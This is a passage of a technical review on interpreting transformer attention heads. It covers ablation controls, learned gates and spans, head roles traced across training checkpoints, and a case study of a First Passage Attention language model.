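Redundancy affects ordinary ablation as well. If either of two heads can do a job, removing just one has no effect, so both look useless even though removing both would badly damage the model. Testing every pair is slow, because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and it would still miss groups of three or more interchangeable heads. Fitting gates avoids this by searching over all heads at once, but it may find only one of several workable combinations.

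Other heads can also compensate without any training. Ablating a head alters the residual stream that heads in later layers read, so their queries, keys and values change. A head that was nearly inactive may then start to supply the missing information. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from what happened in Voita and colleagues' experiment, where roles moved between heads as the weights changed.

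Part of the compensation can come from rescaling, without any change in what the other heads do. Most transformers rescale the final vector to a standard length before predicting the next token. Suppose this vector has an entry of 4 in the direction of the correct answer and 3 in another direction. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the answer's entry 0.80. If one head contributed 2 to the first entry and 1 to the second, its direct contribution to the answer's rescaled entry is 2/5, or 0.40. Removing the head leaves entries of 2 and 2, and the answer's entry becomes 0.71 after rescaling, a loss of only 0.09.

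Researchers can detect compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution, as LOCOS measures it, with the total effect of removing the head. A large direct contribution with a small total effect suggests that other components have compensated for the removal. Researchers can also keep later heads from responding to the ablation by holding their outputs at their original values.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head adds 5.2 in some direction at tokens before nouns and 4.8 at other tokens, with an average of 5. Setting its output to zero removes the entire contribution, and later layers that rely on the constant part may fail in ways unrelated to nouns. Replacing the output with its average removes only the 0.2 difference from the average, which carries the information about the text. The broadcasting sinks in vision transformers are a real example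 of such near-constant output, since they add nearly the same vector at every position.

This matters for fitted gates because studies differ in what a closed gate puts in place of the head's normal output. In Causal Head Gating and in Liu and Chu's experiments, a closed gate sets the output to zero, so a gate might stay open only because the model needs a constant from the head. In DuoAttention, the head still attends to the first and most recent tokens when its gate is closed, so a constant from a sink at the start of the text would survive. A gate could also mix a head's actual output with its average output, which would test whether the model needs the part of the output that varies.

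### Random heads as a control

Removing any large set of heads does some damage, so ablating a selected set shows little without a comparison. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for the 16 heads they found in Llama-3.1-8B and the 16 they found in the same way in Qwen2.5-7B. They ablated the selected heads in each model and tested it on questions about texts of 32,000 tokens, then repeated the test with random sets of heads from the same layers ablated instead.

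| Heads ablated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| 16 random heads (median of 23 sets) | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| 16 selected heads | 54.4 | 44.1 |
| 64 random heads (median of 10 sets) | 48.2 | – |
| 64 selected heads | 7.1 | – |

The random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones, which rules out the explanation that those layers are simply important. In the last row, ablating 64 selected heads lowered Llama's score by 75 points, and ablating 64 random ones lowered it by 34, so a large part of the drop does not depend on which heads were selected.

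Scores varied among the random sets. For Llama, the selected heads scored 21.05 points below the mean of the 23 random sets, which puts that mean at about 75.5, nearly four points below the median. The worse half of the random sets must therefore have averaged at least eight points below the median. This could be due to a single critical head in some of the sets or to harmful combinations of heads.

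The same doubt applies to the selected heads, because ablating just one of them could cause most of the damage. Some related evidence comes from a memory system that Ma and colleagues built, which uses these heads' attention to choose 2,048 tokens for the model to reread. In a text of 32,000 tokens, the chosen tokens contained the answer 80.1% of the time with all 16 heads and 81.6% with the top head alone. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were 80.9% and 79.9%, so the other 15 heads added almost nothing to the search. This is a good reason not to give all 16 heads the same role based only on a joint ablation, though it does not show that the model itself relies on one head. Ablating each head alone, and then restoring each one while the other 15 stay off, would show how the effect divides among them.

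Ablation results can be similar even when the mechanisms differ. Ma and colleagues found that the selected heads in Llama mostly behaved like induction heads, attending to the token after a word from the question, whereas those in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching word itself.

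## Gates and head roles followed through training

A gate's final value does not show when the head acquired it. Researchers can find out by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and measuring every head's gate in each one. For example, two heads might end with average forget gates of 0.9 and 0.99. If these averages separated early in training and stayed apart, that is better evidence of a stable difference than if they crossed several times, most recently just before training stopped.

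Neither history shows why the heads separated. One head may have taken on a local role, but a penalty, a different starting value or a change in another weight can also make two curves diverge.

### Model history and fitting history

The changes in a gate's value during fitting contain no information about how the model developed, because fitting begins after the model has been trained. In DuoAttention, for example, no head changes its role while the gate values change.

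The paths can still look like heads taking on different roles. In the simplified case from the previous section, fitting minimises $D(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.05\alpha$, where $D$ is the error from closing the gate. With small steps of plain gradient descent from $\alpha = 1$, the gate follows

$$\alpha(\tau) = 1 - \frac{0.025}{D}\left(1 - e^{-2D\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

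| Error from closing the gate ($D$) | Gate at $\tau = 0.2$ | Gate at $\tau = 10$ | Gate at $\tau = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.684 | 0.503 |

The penalty pushes equally on every gate, so all three start falling at the same speed. Their values then diverge as the error from closing them grows, although the heads themselves never change.

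The gates that researchers keep may not come from the final step of fitting. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) fits on-off gates to a frozen model for 1,000 steps, then keeps the configuration that scored best on any single batch of eight sequences, regardless of the step.

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a new task, is an intermediate case. Bhargava (2020), in *Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations*, added learned spans to a model pretrained on images and text, then trained the spans and the other weights together to answer questions about pictures. Spans shrank steadily in the layers that handled only text or only images, and grew in middle layers that combined the two. Bhargava interprets longer spans as a sign of more complex input. But the spans had random values when fine-tuning began, so their changes can only show how the layers adjusted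 to the new task.

Researchers can use gates to track head roles through training if they fit new gates to each checkpoint, using the same starting value and penalty each time. They would need several seeds per checkpoint, since the labels in Causal Head Gating often changed from one fit to the next.

### A complexity measure for each head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed all 16 heads of a small language model without gates through 50,000 training steps. The model has two layers of eight heads and about 3 million parameters.

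The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely a head's weights have to be set for the model to keep its current loss. Hold every other weight fixed, and consider all nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. If these settings fill a volume $V(t)$, the coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

The coefficient is roughly the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the error. If the loss rises with the square of a single weight's distance from its best value, the allowed range is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, and the coefficient is 1/2. Ten independent weights of this kind give a coefficient of 5. A weight that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing. A high coefficient therefore indicates that the head's weights contain a lot of information, but it doesn't show what the information is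 for.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by running noisy training steps that kept the head's weights near their original values, then multiplying the average rise in loss by 30. The estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also have no correct values for transformers to check it against, and they trust the ordering of the heads more than the numbers.

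### How the curves grouped

The researchers classified the heads separately to see whether the curves reflected their roles. For each head, they replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples. A program then checked whether each prediction completed a repeated phrase, a pair such as brackets or "neither … nor", or a common sequence of tokens with or without gaps. They labeled each head with the pattern that explained the largest share of its predictions, even if that share was below half, and also inspected examples by eye.

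The labels were based on attention maps and induction scores as well as ablation. Attention maps identified the previous-token heads and the current-token head, and the induction heads already had high induction scores. The model had two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which mostly completed common sequences. Some multigram heads had narrower roles. Bracket-like pairs explained 98% of the predictions of one head but only 23% of those of another with the same sublabel.

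The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged, and heads with the same label tended to have curves of the same shape. In the second layer, four clustering methods that used only the curves consistently separated the two induction heads from the other six. The clusters matched the labels less closely in the first layer, where using two clusters grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by eye, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Applying the clusters to three new training runs was a better test, and they mostly matched the heads' labels there too.

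The curves also showed differences that were not visible in the final values. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher coefficient and its curve peaked several thousand steps later. Ablation supported both findings. The head that peaked later mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, and ablating each head in turn showed that they had begun to help with prediction from context at different times.

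Some heads changed roles after the curves had separated, so early separation doesn't show that a head already had its final role. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald", but by the end of training it mostly helped with bracket matching. Another first-layer head initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and a second-layer head later took over.

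### From tracking heads to changing the data

In a follow-up on the same model, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured how each head affects particular predictions. They made many small changes to a head's weights and calculated its susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\left(\Delta L,\; \ell - L\right)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $\Delta L$ is the rise in $L$ from changing that head, and $\ell$ is the loss on one token. A negative value means that changes that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, so the head probably helps the model predict that token.

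At step 900, different kinds of token had similar susceptibilities. These susceptibilities diverged quickly between steps 900 and 9,000, and the change looked much the same in four training runs. However, most of the variation came from all heads supporting or opposing a token together. This shared pattern explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Differences between heads seem to have grown, but they still accounted for little of the variance.

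*Patterning* (2026) tests why heads develop by changing the training data. When training was changed to suppress induction, susceptibilities for repeated phrases almost vanished. This is much better evidence of causes than a curve from one ordinary run. However, experiments aimed at spaces and brackets also changed how heads responded to numbers, so the method is not perfectly selective. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, an openly released language model with 14 million parameters, and finds 510 interpretable groups of tokens. The groups stay coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

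Divergence is easier to interpret when researchers can read a head's function from its weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a two-head model that learned to sort numbers. The heads first copied partly overlapping sets of numbers, then split the numbers into separate ranges.

Larger models rarely allow this. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares the weights of heads in Pythia-1.4B with a pattern predicted from the earliest stage of training. The heads in layer 13 diverged from one another faster than those in layers 2 and 24. The paper calls this specialisation, but the measurements show only that the weights diverged.

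### Penalties on span

A penalty can increase or reduce the differences between heads, depending on its strength and form. In *Adaptive Transformers in RL*, Parker, Kumar and Naderian (2020) gave learned attention spans to a three-layer agent that played a memory game. The agent saw an object in one room, teleported to another, and had to choose the object that did not match. The researchers expected short spans in the lower layers and long ones in the upper layers, as in the character-level model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

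They raised the penalty until the score stopped improving. At the final strength of 0.025, the longest span was 33 steps in the first layer and 2 in each of the second and third. The agent averaged 8.84 points, compared with 7.17 for a similar agent without learned spans, so the short spans evidently did not ruin its play.

Parker and colleagues suspect that the game did not need the upper two layers. The first layer may instead have retrieved information from the past, which the upper layers then processed without needing a long span. Removing the upper layers and retraining would test this. Parker and colleagues found that one layer did about as well as three on the video game Pong, but Pong requires little memory.

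They also tracked spans at other penalty strengths, which is the right control for whether the penalty caused the difference between layers. If the same layers have the longest spans over a wide range of penalties, including none, the penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

The form of the penalty also affects which spans a model learns. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) compared penalties in agents that played four Atari games. A penalty proportional to each span produced a mixture of very short and very long spans, while one proportional to the span's square favoured moderate lengths. The proportional penalty adds the same amount for each unit of length, so a few spans can keep growing if they improve performance enough to outweigh it, whereas the squared penalty adds more per unit as a span grows. Two distinct groups of spans may therefore result from the penalty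 rather than from two kinds of head, and repeating the training with another form of penalty would help to show which explanation is right.

De Dios Allegue and colleagues trained a Pong agent with learned spans that all started at 6 and had a maximum of 20. They report that the spans "drift inconsistently", with some collapsing and others growing far beyond the useful range. They conclude that learned spans capture the game's short, steady dependencies poorly. The agent scored −19.6, compared with −14.5 for the same design without learned spans and −20.7 for random play. It had hardly learned the game, so there is little reason to expect that its heads had useful roles. The published chart compares only the final spans with the starting value, so it can't show when they drifted.

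### Starting values and falling learning rates

De Dios Allegue and colleagues also tried starting spans of 2, 6 and 10, which gave Pong scores of −18.5, −19.6 and −18.7. They interpret such results as robustness to the starting value, but similar scores do not show that the spans reached the same final values. Checking that would require comparing the final spans.

Starting values can also exaggerate a divergence on a graph. For a forget gate that does not depend on the text, Lin and colleagues define the time it takes attention to decay to about 37% as

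$$T(b) = \frac{1}{-\log \sigma(b)}$$

where $b$ is the gate's bias. Suppose two heads start with biases of 1 and 5, so their decay times are 3.2 and 149 tokens. If training raises both biases by 1, the times become 7.9 and 404. The gap grows from 146 to 396 tokens, although training changed both biases by the same amount. Plotting the biases as well would reveal this. Retraining with the same starting value for every head would show whether the heads separate without a head start.

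In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) gave each layer of a 12-layer model access to two memories made of learned vectors, one private to the layer and one shared by all layers. Gates controlled how much each layer took from each memory, so the gates belonged to layers, not attention heads. All the gates started at the same value, but those for the private memories spread apart during training and ended at 0.42 ± 0.13 across layers, while those for the shared memory ended at 0.30 ± 0.03. Frey and colleagues suggest that layers need different kinds and amounts of private information.

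Within each model, all the gates had the same initial bias, so their spread started close to zero and almost any movement, including random drift, would have increased it. A growing spread is therefore weak evidence of specialisation until the same layers end high and the same layers end low across several seeds. The starting bias may also have had lasting effects. Models whose gates began nearly closed, half open and nearly open averaged 47.2%, 48.1% and 51.1% on commonsense tests, although these differences could be due to chance.

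Gates may settle at different levels only because the learning rate became too low before they reached their best values. Frey and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, as is common. If such a schedule falls to zero, the last tenth of training contributes only 0.16% of the summed learning rate, compared with about 20% for the first tenth, so the gates can barely move by then. One control is to resume training from a late checkpoint with a higher, constant learning rate and see whether the gates stay apart. Bhargava's learning rate instead rose and fell in cycles, which could make spans change faster or slower without any change in what the layers needed.

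### Compensation by other weights

A gate's curve can fall while the signal that passes through it stays the same, if other weights grow to compensate. This can easily happen with the private memories in Frey and colleagues' model, because each layer has its own stored values, while all layers share the values in the common memory. Some of the wider spread among the private gates could therefore come from differences in the scale of the layers' stored values.

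The control for a head's output gate is to measure both what the head adds to the residual stream and the effect of ablating it at every checkpoint. If the gate falls but both stay constant, the head has not become less active.

Freezing the other weights also prevents them from compensating for the gates. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) trains gates that select which tokens each query can attend to, with the queries, keys and values frozen. Learned gates reached a perplexity of 37.29, compared with 46.86 for random ones. The paper argues that learned gates have a much smaller advantage when everything trains together, because the other weights adapt to the gates. With the other weights frozen, more than 99% of the improvement came in the first 500 of 10,000 steps. This speed shows how easily the gates can fit a finished model, so it can't be used to infer how long the model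 took to develop its attention patterns.

### Head numbers across seeds

A head's number within its layer has no consistent meaning across seeds, as four training runs by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues illustrate. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
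| 1 | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every run developed all three kinds of head, but in different places and sometimes in different numbers. Averaging head 1:6 over the four runs would mix two induction heads with two multigram heads.

The chart of spans in the Pong agent has this flaw because it averages heads with the same number over five seeds. Suppose that in each run one of eight heads had a span of 20 and the others had spans of 2. If the head with the long span had a different number in each run, five of the averages would be 5.6 and the other three would be 2. The sharp division within each run would look like a mild difference with a lot of noise.

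Researchers can avoid this by matching heads by what they do, or by sorting each run's values before comparing them. Bali and colleagues matched heads by their attention maps and found that letting a head match one in any layer raised the similarity only slightly. Most of the best matches came from a similar depth. Their method lets several heads share the same partner, so a high score does not establish a one-to-one correspondence. They also found that the residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads, which suggests that models can divide similar work between heads in different ways.

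The timing of a head role's emergence seems to be more consistent than its position in the model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention rose sharply at around step 1,000 in all of them, somewhat earlier in the larger models. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In the smallest model, however, the strongest previous-token head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

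Trott's curves show the highest previous-token score of any head at each checkpoint, so they can rise smoothly even if one head loses the pattern and another gains it. High correlations are also easy to get when every curve starts low, rises once and stays high. Trott notes that the study did not test what these heads contribute to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that may help to interpret ambiguous words also appear at comparable points in training in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

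*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) combines attention with ablation. Its small models trained with a built-in bias that a gate faded to zero by about step 1,050. The first-layer head that became most important under ablation was different in each of the three seeds, as was the second-layer head that attended most to the token needed for the answer. In all three seeds, the effect of ablation first passed the paper's threshold at step 1,200, and attention to the correct token did so at step 1,500. The measurements were 300 steps apart, so the actual crossing times could still differ between seeds by almost that much.

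## One model read in several ways: First Passage Attention

Few studies apply observation, checkpoints and intervention to the same model. Liu did, using a 110-million-parameter language model trained with First Passage Attention, a gate design that can handle the backspace example. Liu's labels for the model's heads barely changed over most of training, but the model came to depend much more on the gates behind those labels.

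### How a later token removes an earlier one

At every position, each head computes three numbers from the layer's input. One is a step $\delta$, and the running total of the steps so far is the walk, $W$. The other two are offsets, $g$ and $h$. Together they give each position $u$ a field value and each key $s$ a level:

$$\phi_u = W_u + g_u, \qquad \psi_s = W_s + h_s$$

A key keeps its full logit as long as the field stays at or above the key's level. If the field later dips below that level, the head lowers the logit in proportion to the deepest dip so far:

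$$b_{ts} = \beta \min\left(0,\; \min_{s < u \le t} \phi_u - \psi_s\right)$$

Each head learns a positive strength $\beta$. A key is alive if its bias $b_{ts}$ is zero and dead if the bias is negative. The lowest field value after a key cannot rise as the text grows, so a dead key stays dead.

In the backspace example, suppose the offsets are zero, each letter raises the walk by 1, the backspace lowers it by 1, and $\beta = 4$.

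| Token | Walk | Lowest later value | Bias once the user has typed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| t | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Backspace | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| r | 3 | – | 0 |

Only t has a level above a later value of the walk. If the query matches all four letters equally well and the backspace token poorly, c, a and r each get about a third of the attention, and t gets about 0.6%. A forget gate is the special case in which the offsets are zero and the walk never rises, so it can only keep an unbroken run of recent tokens.

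The bias depends on a dip's depth but not its duration, whereas removal scores in Selective Attention add up over time. Liu trained single layers to weight keys by the depth of a dip whose lowest point lasted one or two tokens. First Passage Attention succeeded on 13 of 15 seeds and Selective Attention on none. When the duration was fixed, Selective Attention succeeded on all 15.

Training does not always reach a solution that the design allows. One head can in principle keep any subset of keys, but when Liu trained heads to do so with 10, 14 and 18 keys, they succeeded on 11, 12 and 13 of 15 seeds, respectively. Another task required finding a name among only the keys that were still alive. The full design succeeded on all 15 seeds, and versions without key levels or without content matching succeeded on none. In that task, at least, the gate's values alone would not have explained what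 the head did.

### Observations planned in advance

The language model has 12 layers of 12 heads. Liu trained it on 2.7 billion tokens with a context of 2,048. Its perplexity on test text was 17.5, compared with 17.9 for a Forgetting Transformer trained on the same data.

Liu preregistered an analysis of the finished model, fixing the method before seeing the results. The analysis used thresholds instead of the exact definitions. A key counted as dead if its bias was below −10, which multiplies its exponential by less than 0.00005, and as alive if its bias was at least −1, which multiplies it by at least 0.37. Keys in between had neither label. Setting thresholds in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the ones that make heads look most specialised, but other thresholds would still give different counts.

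Across 256 windows of test text, the median head marked 96.5% of keys as dead and 0.3% as alive. The analysis covered only queries in the second half of each window, where 0.3% is about five keys. The median doesn't show how much text the whole model keeps, because a few heads kept nearly everything. In a separate measurement over the full context length, 34% of keys across all heads had a bias above −10.

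In 19 of the 144 heads, spread over nine layers, more than 10% of the sets of alive keys included a key older than a dead one. No forget gate can keep an older key alive after a newer one has died. In two first-layer heads, nearly all the sets were like this, and most of the attention went to alive keys older than the newest dead one. This attention is better evidence of learned protection than an alive key alone, because it shows that the heads attended to the old tokens they had kept.

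Liu also counted how many keys each kind of token killed. A head that keeps a steady number of keys has to lose about one for each new token, and the average over 95 local heads was 0.98. A token is therefore notable only if it kills many more than one. The end-of-document marker killed 15. Capitalised words without a space before them, which often start a new line, killed between 4.5 and 8.2.

### Steps at brackets

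A walk could in principle track brackets by rising at an opening bracket and falling by the same amount at the closing one. This would remove the keys inside the brackets and keep those before them. Liu's preregistered analysis compared each head's walk with the depth of bracket nesting, after removing the steady trend from both. As a control, Liu shifted the bracket depths along the text so that they no longer lined up with the brackets.

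In 82 of the 144 heads, the correlation was stronger than the controls could explain, even after correcting for multiple tests. But the largest correlation was only 0.248, and the median size was 0.032. These small correlations were significant because they recurred over 256 windows. Liu treats them as descriptive and does not claim they are evidence that the model tracks brackets, partly because the measure mixes bracket depth with the order of positions at the same depth.

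The head with the strongest contrast in one window shows why this caution is needed. Its walk rose by 4.70 on average where brackets opened, fell by 5.51 where they closed, and fell by 0.29 at other tokens. With ten ordinary tokens inside a pair of brackets, the walk would end about 3.7 below where it started. If the offsets were zero, the head would suppress the keys before the brackets as well as those inside. Liu notes that this walk and those of the heads chosen for two other windows fell almost in a straight line across their whole windows, so all three heads behaved much like forget gates.

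### Heads chosen by inspection

The most vivid descriptions of individual heads come from exploratory checks that Liu ran on 12 windows of validation text, outside the preregistered plan. Liu picked the heads by looking through the results.

The tenth head in the first layer kept capitalised words and dropped digits. After 256 more tokens, it still kept 93% of capitalised words and 83% of word continuations (the later pieces of words that the model splits), but no digits. In a news report, articles, prepositions and punctuation lost their weight at the next token, while the head kept words such as "said" and "page".

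This comparison matches tokens by age and corrects for how common they are, but it does not match their positions in the text.

The model has no position encoding apart from the bias, so in the first layer the step and offsets at each position depend only on the token there. A first-layer head therefore cannot keep a digit in a text where it matters and drop the same digit in a text where it does not. Even an untrained head would probably assign higher levels to some tokens than to others, so a preference for certain tokens is weak evidence of a useful role. It would help to compare the head with its state before training, and to measure the loss after removing the capitalised words from this head's view alone.

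Other heads responded to document boundaries. Liu classed a head as a document head if it kept at least 80% of keys within a document and at most 5% across a boundary. In one passage, a head in the fourth layer dropped 36 of 39 earlier keys at the end-of-document marker and the other three at the marker that opened the next document.

The document heads suit the training data, which joins unrelated documents in one window. In text without document boundaries, they would keep nearly everything and look like ordinary global heads. Liu did not ablate them separately.

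### The same labels at three checkpoints

Liu ran the exploratory checks at steps 1,500, 3,250 and 5,150 (the end of training), and sorted heads by how long a key typically stayed alive: under 64 tokens for local heads, 64 to 1,023 for middle heads, and longer for global heads. Losses are in nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, and a rise of 0.01 nats per token raises perplexity by about 1%.

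| | Step 1,500 | Step 3,250 | Step 5,150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local heads | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Middle heads | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Global heads | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Document heads | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Loss with the bias | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.82 |
| Loss without the bias | 6.59 | 7.34 | 7.83 |
| Increase from removing the bias | 3.43 | 4.42 | 5.01 |

The harm from removing the bias kept growing after step 1,500, although the head counts had settled by then. Only about a fifth of the growth came from the intact model improving. The rest came from the model performing worse without its bias, so the other weights were evidently adapting to the gates.

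Individual heads can also change while the totals stay the same. Between steps 1,500 and 3,250, the typical lifetime of a key changed by a factor of two or more in 17 heads. Between step 3,250 and the end, it changed that much in only two. There were nine document heads at both step 3,250 and the end, but a head in the ninth layer lost the label when its retention within documents fell to 76%, so another head must have gained it. With a cut-off of 75%, the ninth-layer head would have kept the label.

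The falling learning rate explains part of the later stability. The last 1,900 steps contributed about 9% of the summed learning rate, compared with about 44% for the 1,750 steps before them. Even so, the increase in loss from removing the bias grew by another 0.59 nats over those last steps.

The checks also began too late to show how the heads separated. The first was at step 1,500, 29% of the way through training, when 90 heads were already local. Without a measurement of the untrained model, we can't tell how many of them learned a short reach and how many started with one.

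The preregistered analysis found 19 heads that often kept an older key after dropping a newer one, while the exploratory analysis found 14 at the last checkpoint. This difference could come from the methods rather than a change in the model, because the two analyses used different text and the exploratory one required the pattern at 20% of queries instead of 10%. By the exploratory definition, the number fell from 21 at the first checkpoint to 15 at the second and 14 at the last.

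### Removing parts of the gate

Removing every layer's bias raised perplexity from about 17 to about 2,500. The trained model therefore depends on the bias, but this test doesn't show which of the bias's functions matters. The bias is the model's only position encoding, so removing it also removes most of the information about word order. It also brings back all the dead keys at once, which never happened in training. The damage grew with the number of earlier tokens. At the final checkpoint, the loss without the bias rose from 6.1 nats at the start of a window to 8.7 at the end, while the loss with the bias fell from 3.9 to 2.9.

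One test, on four of the windows, removed the bias from one layer at a time. The increase in loss from removing the first layer's bias grew from 1.49 to 3.48 nats during training, and that layer accounted for most of the total increase. Several of the heads that Liu describes are in the first layer, but the test removed the bias from all 12 heads in that layer at once.

Dropping only the dead keys is a gentler test, and it supports the label. When Liu deleted every key whose bias was below −10, the loss rose by just 0.0004 nats. It could have risen more, because a high content score can outweigh a low bias. The same cut-off raised the Forgetting Transformer's loss by 0.0195 nats, so a bias below −10 was a less reliable sign there that a key no longer mattered.

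Liu also tested whether it matters that heads can keep old keys after dropping newer ones. Forcing every head's alive keys into an unbroken recent run, as a forget gate would, raised the loss by 0.032, 0.031 and 0.032 nats at the three checkpoints, with an increase on all 12 windows each time. The model therefore uses this ability, but the average benefit is small, about 3% of perplexity.

The 0.032-nat increase in loss is still larger than the model's advantage over the Forgetting Transformer, which was 0.019 nats on the test set. The two figures come from different texts, but the comparison suggests that a model trained with forget gates learns to make up for much of what the gates cannot do. Liu likewise concludes only that this trained model relies on the pattern, and leaves open whether a model with forget gates could do the same work in another way. The test also changed every head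 at once, so it cannot show how much of the increase is due to the head that keeps capitalised words.

An average loss can hide a large effect on a few tokens. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with models that use fixed filters in place of attention. Tokens that repeated an uncommon pair of words from earlier in the text made up 6.4% of the data but accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction quality. If the whole increase in loss from forcing recent runs came from a similar share of tokens, it would average about 0.5 nats on each of them.

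The last test measured attention to earlier documents. Each layer's average was between 0.2% and 10% with the bias, and between 10% and 21% without it. Attention spread evenly over all visible keys would have put 42% on earlier documents. Queries and keys therefore also help keep attention away from earlier documents, so the document heads' gates are only part of the explanation.

It is less clear how much the bias and the queries and keys each contribute to favouring the current document. Removing the bias everywhere changes the vectors that reach the later layers, so only the first layer's queries and keys stay the same as in the intact model. Queries may also favour the current document because its words are more closely related, without any learned rule about boundaries.

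### A bias that kept a needed head from forming

All of these tests changed a model after training. Multi-query associative recall, a task, shows what a gate can do during training. Arora and colleagues designed it to resemble how ordinary text repeats earlier associations. The model reads pairs of keys and values and has to give the right value when a key returns. The keys and values here are tokens in the text, not a head's internal vectors. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3.

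Transformers usually solve this in two steps. A head in the first layer attends from each value to the key just before it, so the position of the 3 also encodes "C". An induction head in the second layer then attends from the second C to that position and copies the 3.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, confirmed this in small models that answered one query at a time. Replacing the relevant key in the text cut the probability of the right answer from nearly 100% to about 5%. They then restored the original internal vector at a single position between the two layers. Restoring it at the value brought the probability back to nearly 100%, but restoring it at the key or the query hardly helped. The first layer must therefore have already moved the key's identity to the value's position.

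Liu trained two-layer models on the version with many queries. Ordinary attention succeeded on all 15 seeds, the Forgetting Transformer on 14, and First Passage Attention on none. In pilot runs, the first layer learned early a bias that suppressed attention from each value to its own key. A single dip at the value is enough to do this. The previous-token head therefore never formed, and without it the second layer could not find the value that matched a query.

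When Liu trained models without a bias in the first layer, all 15 seeds succeeded. This is strong evidence that the bias caused the failure, because the suspected cause was removed before training. Adding layers did not help. In exploratory runs, models with three and four layers failed on every seed with the full design and succeeded on every seed without the first layer's bias.

Someone who inspected only the first layer after training might have described a head that specialises in ignoring the previous token. That description would fit the attention map, but the pattern caused the model to fail.

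The result also affects how we should read the 5.01 nats. A model can depend heavily on a bias after training even if it could have learned well without it, because its other weights have adapted to it. The recall models had a separate position encoding, so they could lose the first layer's bias without losing word order. The language model might not do as well without it. But finding out whether the model needed the gate to learn requires training it without the gate, rather than removing the gate after training.

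The 110-million-parameter model did develop previous-token heads in its second and third layers, where a large $\beta$ turned the bias into a narrow window of recent tokens. By the end of training, the model copied 93% of the tokens in a passage that was repeated immediately. First Passage Attention therefore does not always prevent such heads, despite the failure on the recall task. It is unknown why the larger model avoided the problem.

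### One seed

All descriptions of the language model's heads come from one training run, so the 256 windows show only that the preregistered patterns recur across texts.

Bali and colleagues studied ordinary transformers with the same layout of 12 layers and 12 heads. In their 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was about 40% to 80% of the way through the network, while early layers were more stable. A head like the one that keeps capitalised words may therefore be more likely to reappear than the document head in the ninth layer. This is only a guess, because their models had no learned bias and they compared attention maps on short prompts.

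Whether a finding holds across runs also depends on what is being compared. Trott distinguishes several ways components of two models can correspond, including their function, their position and when they emerge in training. For example, heads that drop earlier documents at a boundary could appear in every run, but if the ninth head in the fourth layer does this with one seed, it need not do so with another.

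Liu trained a second model of the same design with another seed, but only to measure the speed of a newer version of the software. Applying the preregistered analysis to that model would be an easy way to test whether the proportions of local and global heads recur. Matching heads across the two models by the kinds of token they keep would then show whether the second model also has a head that keeps capitalised words and drops digits.
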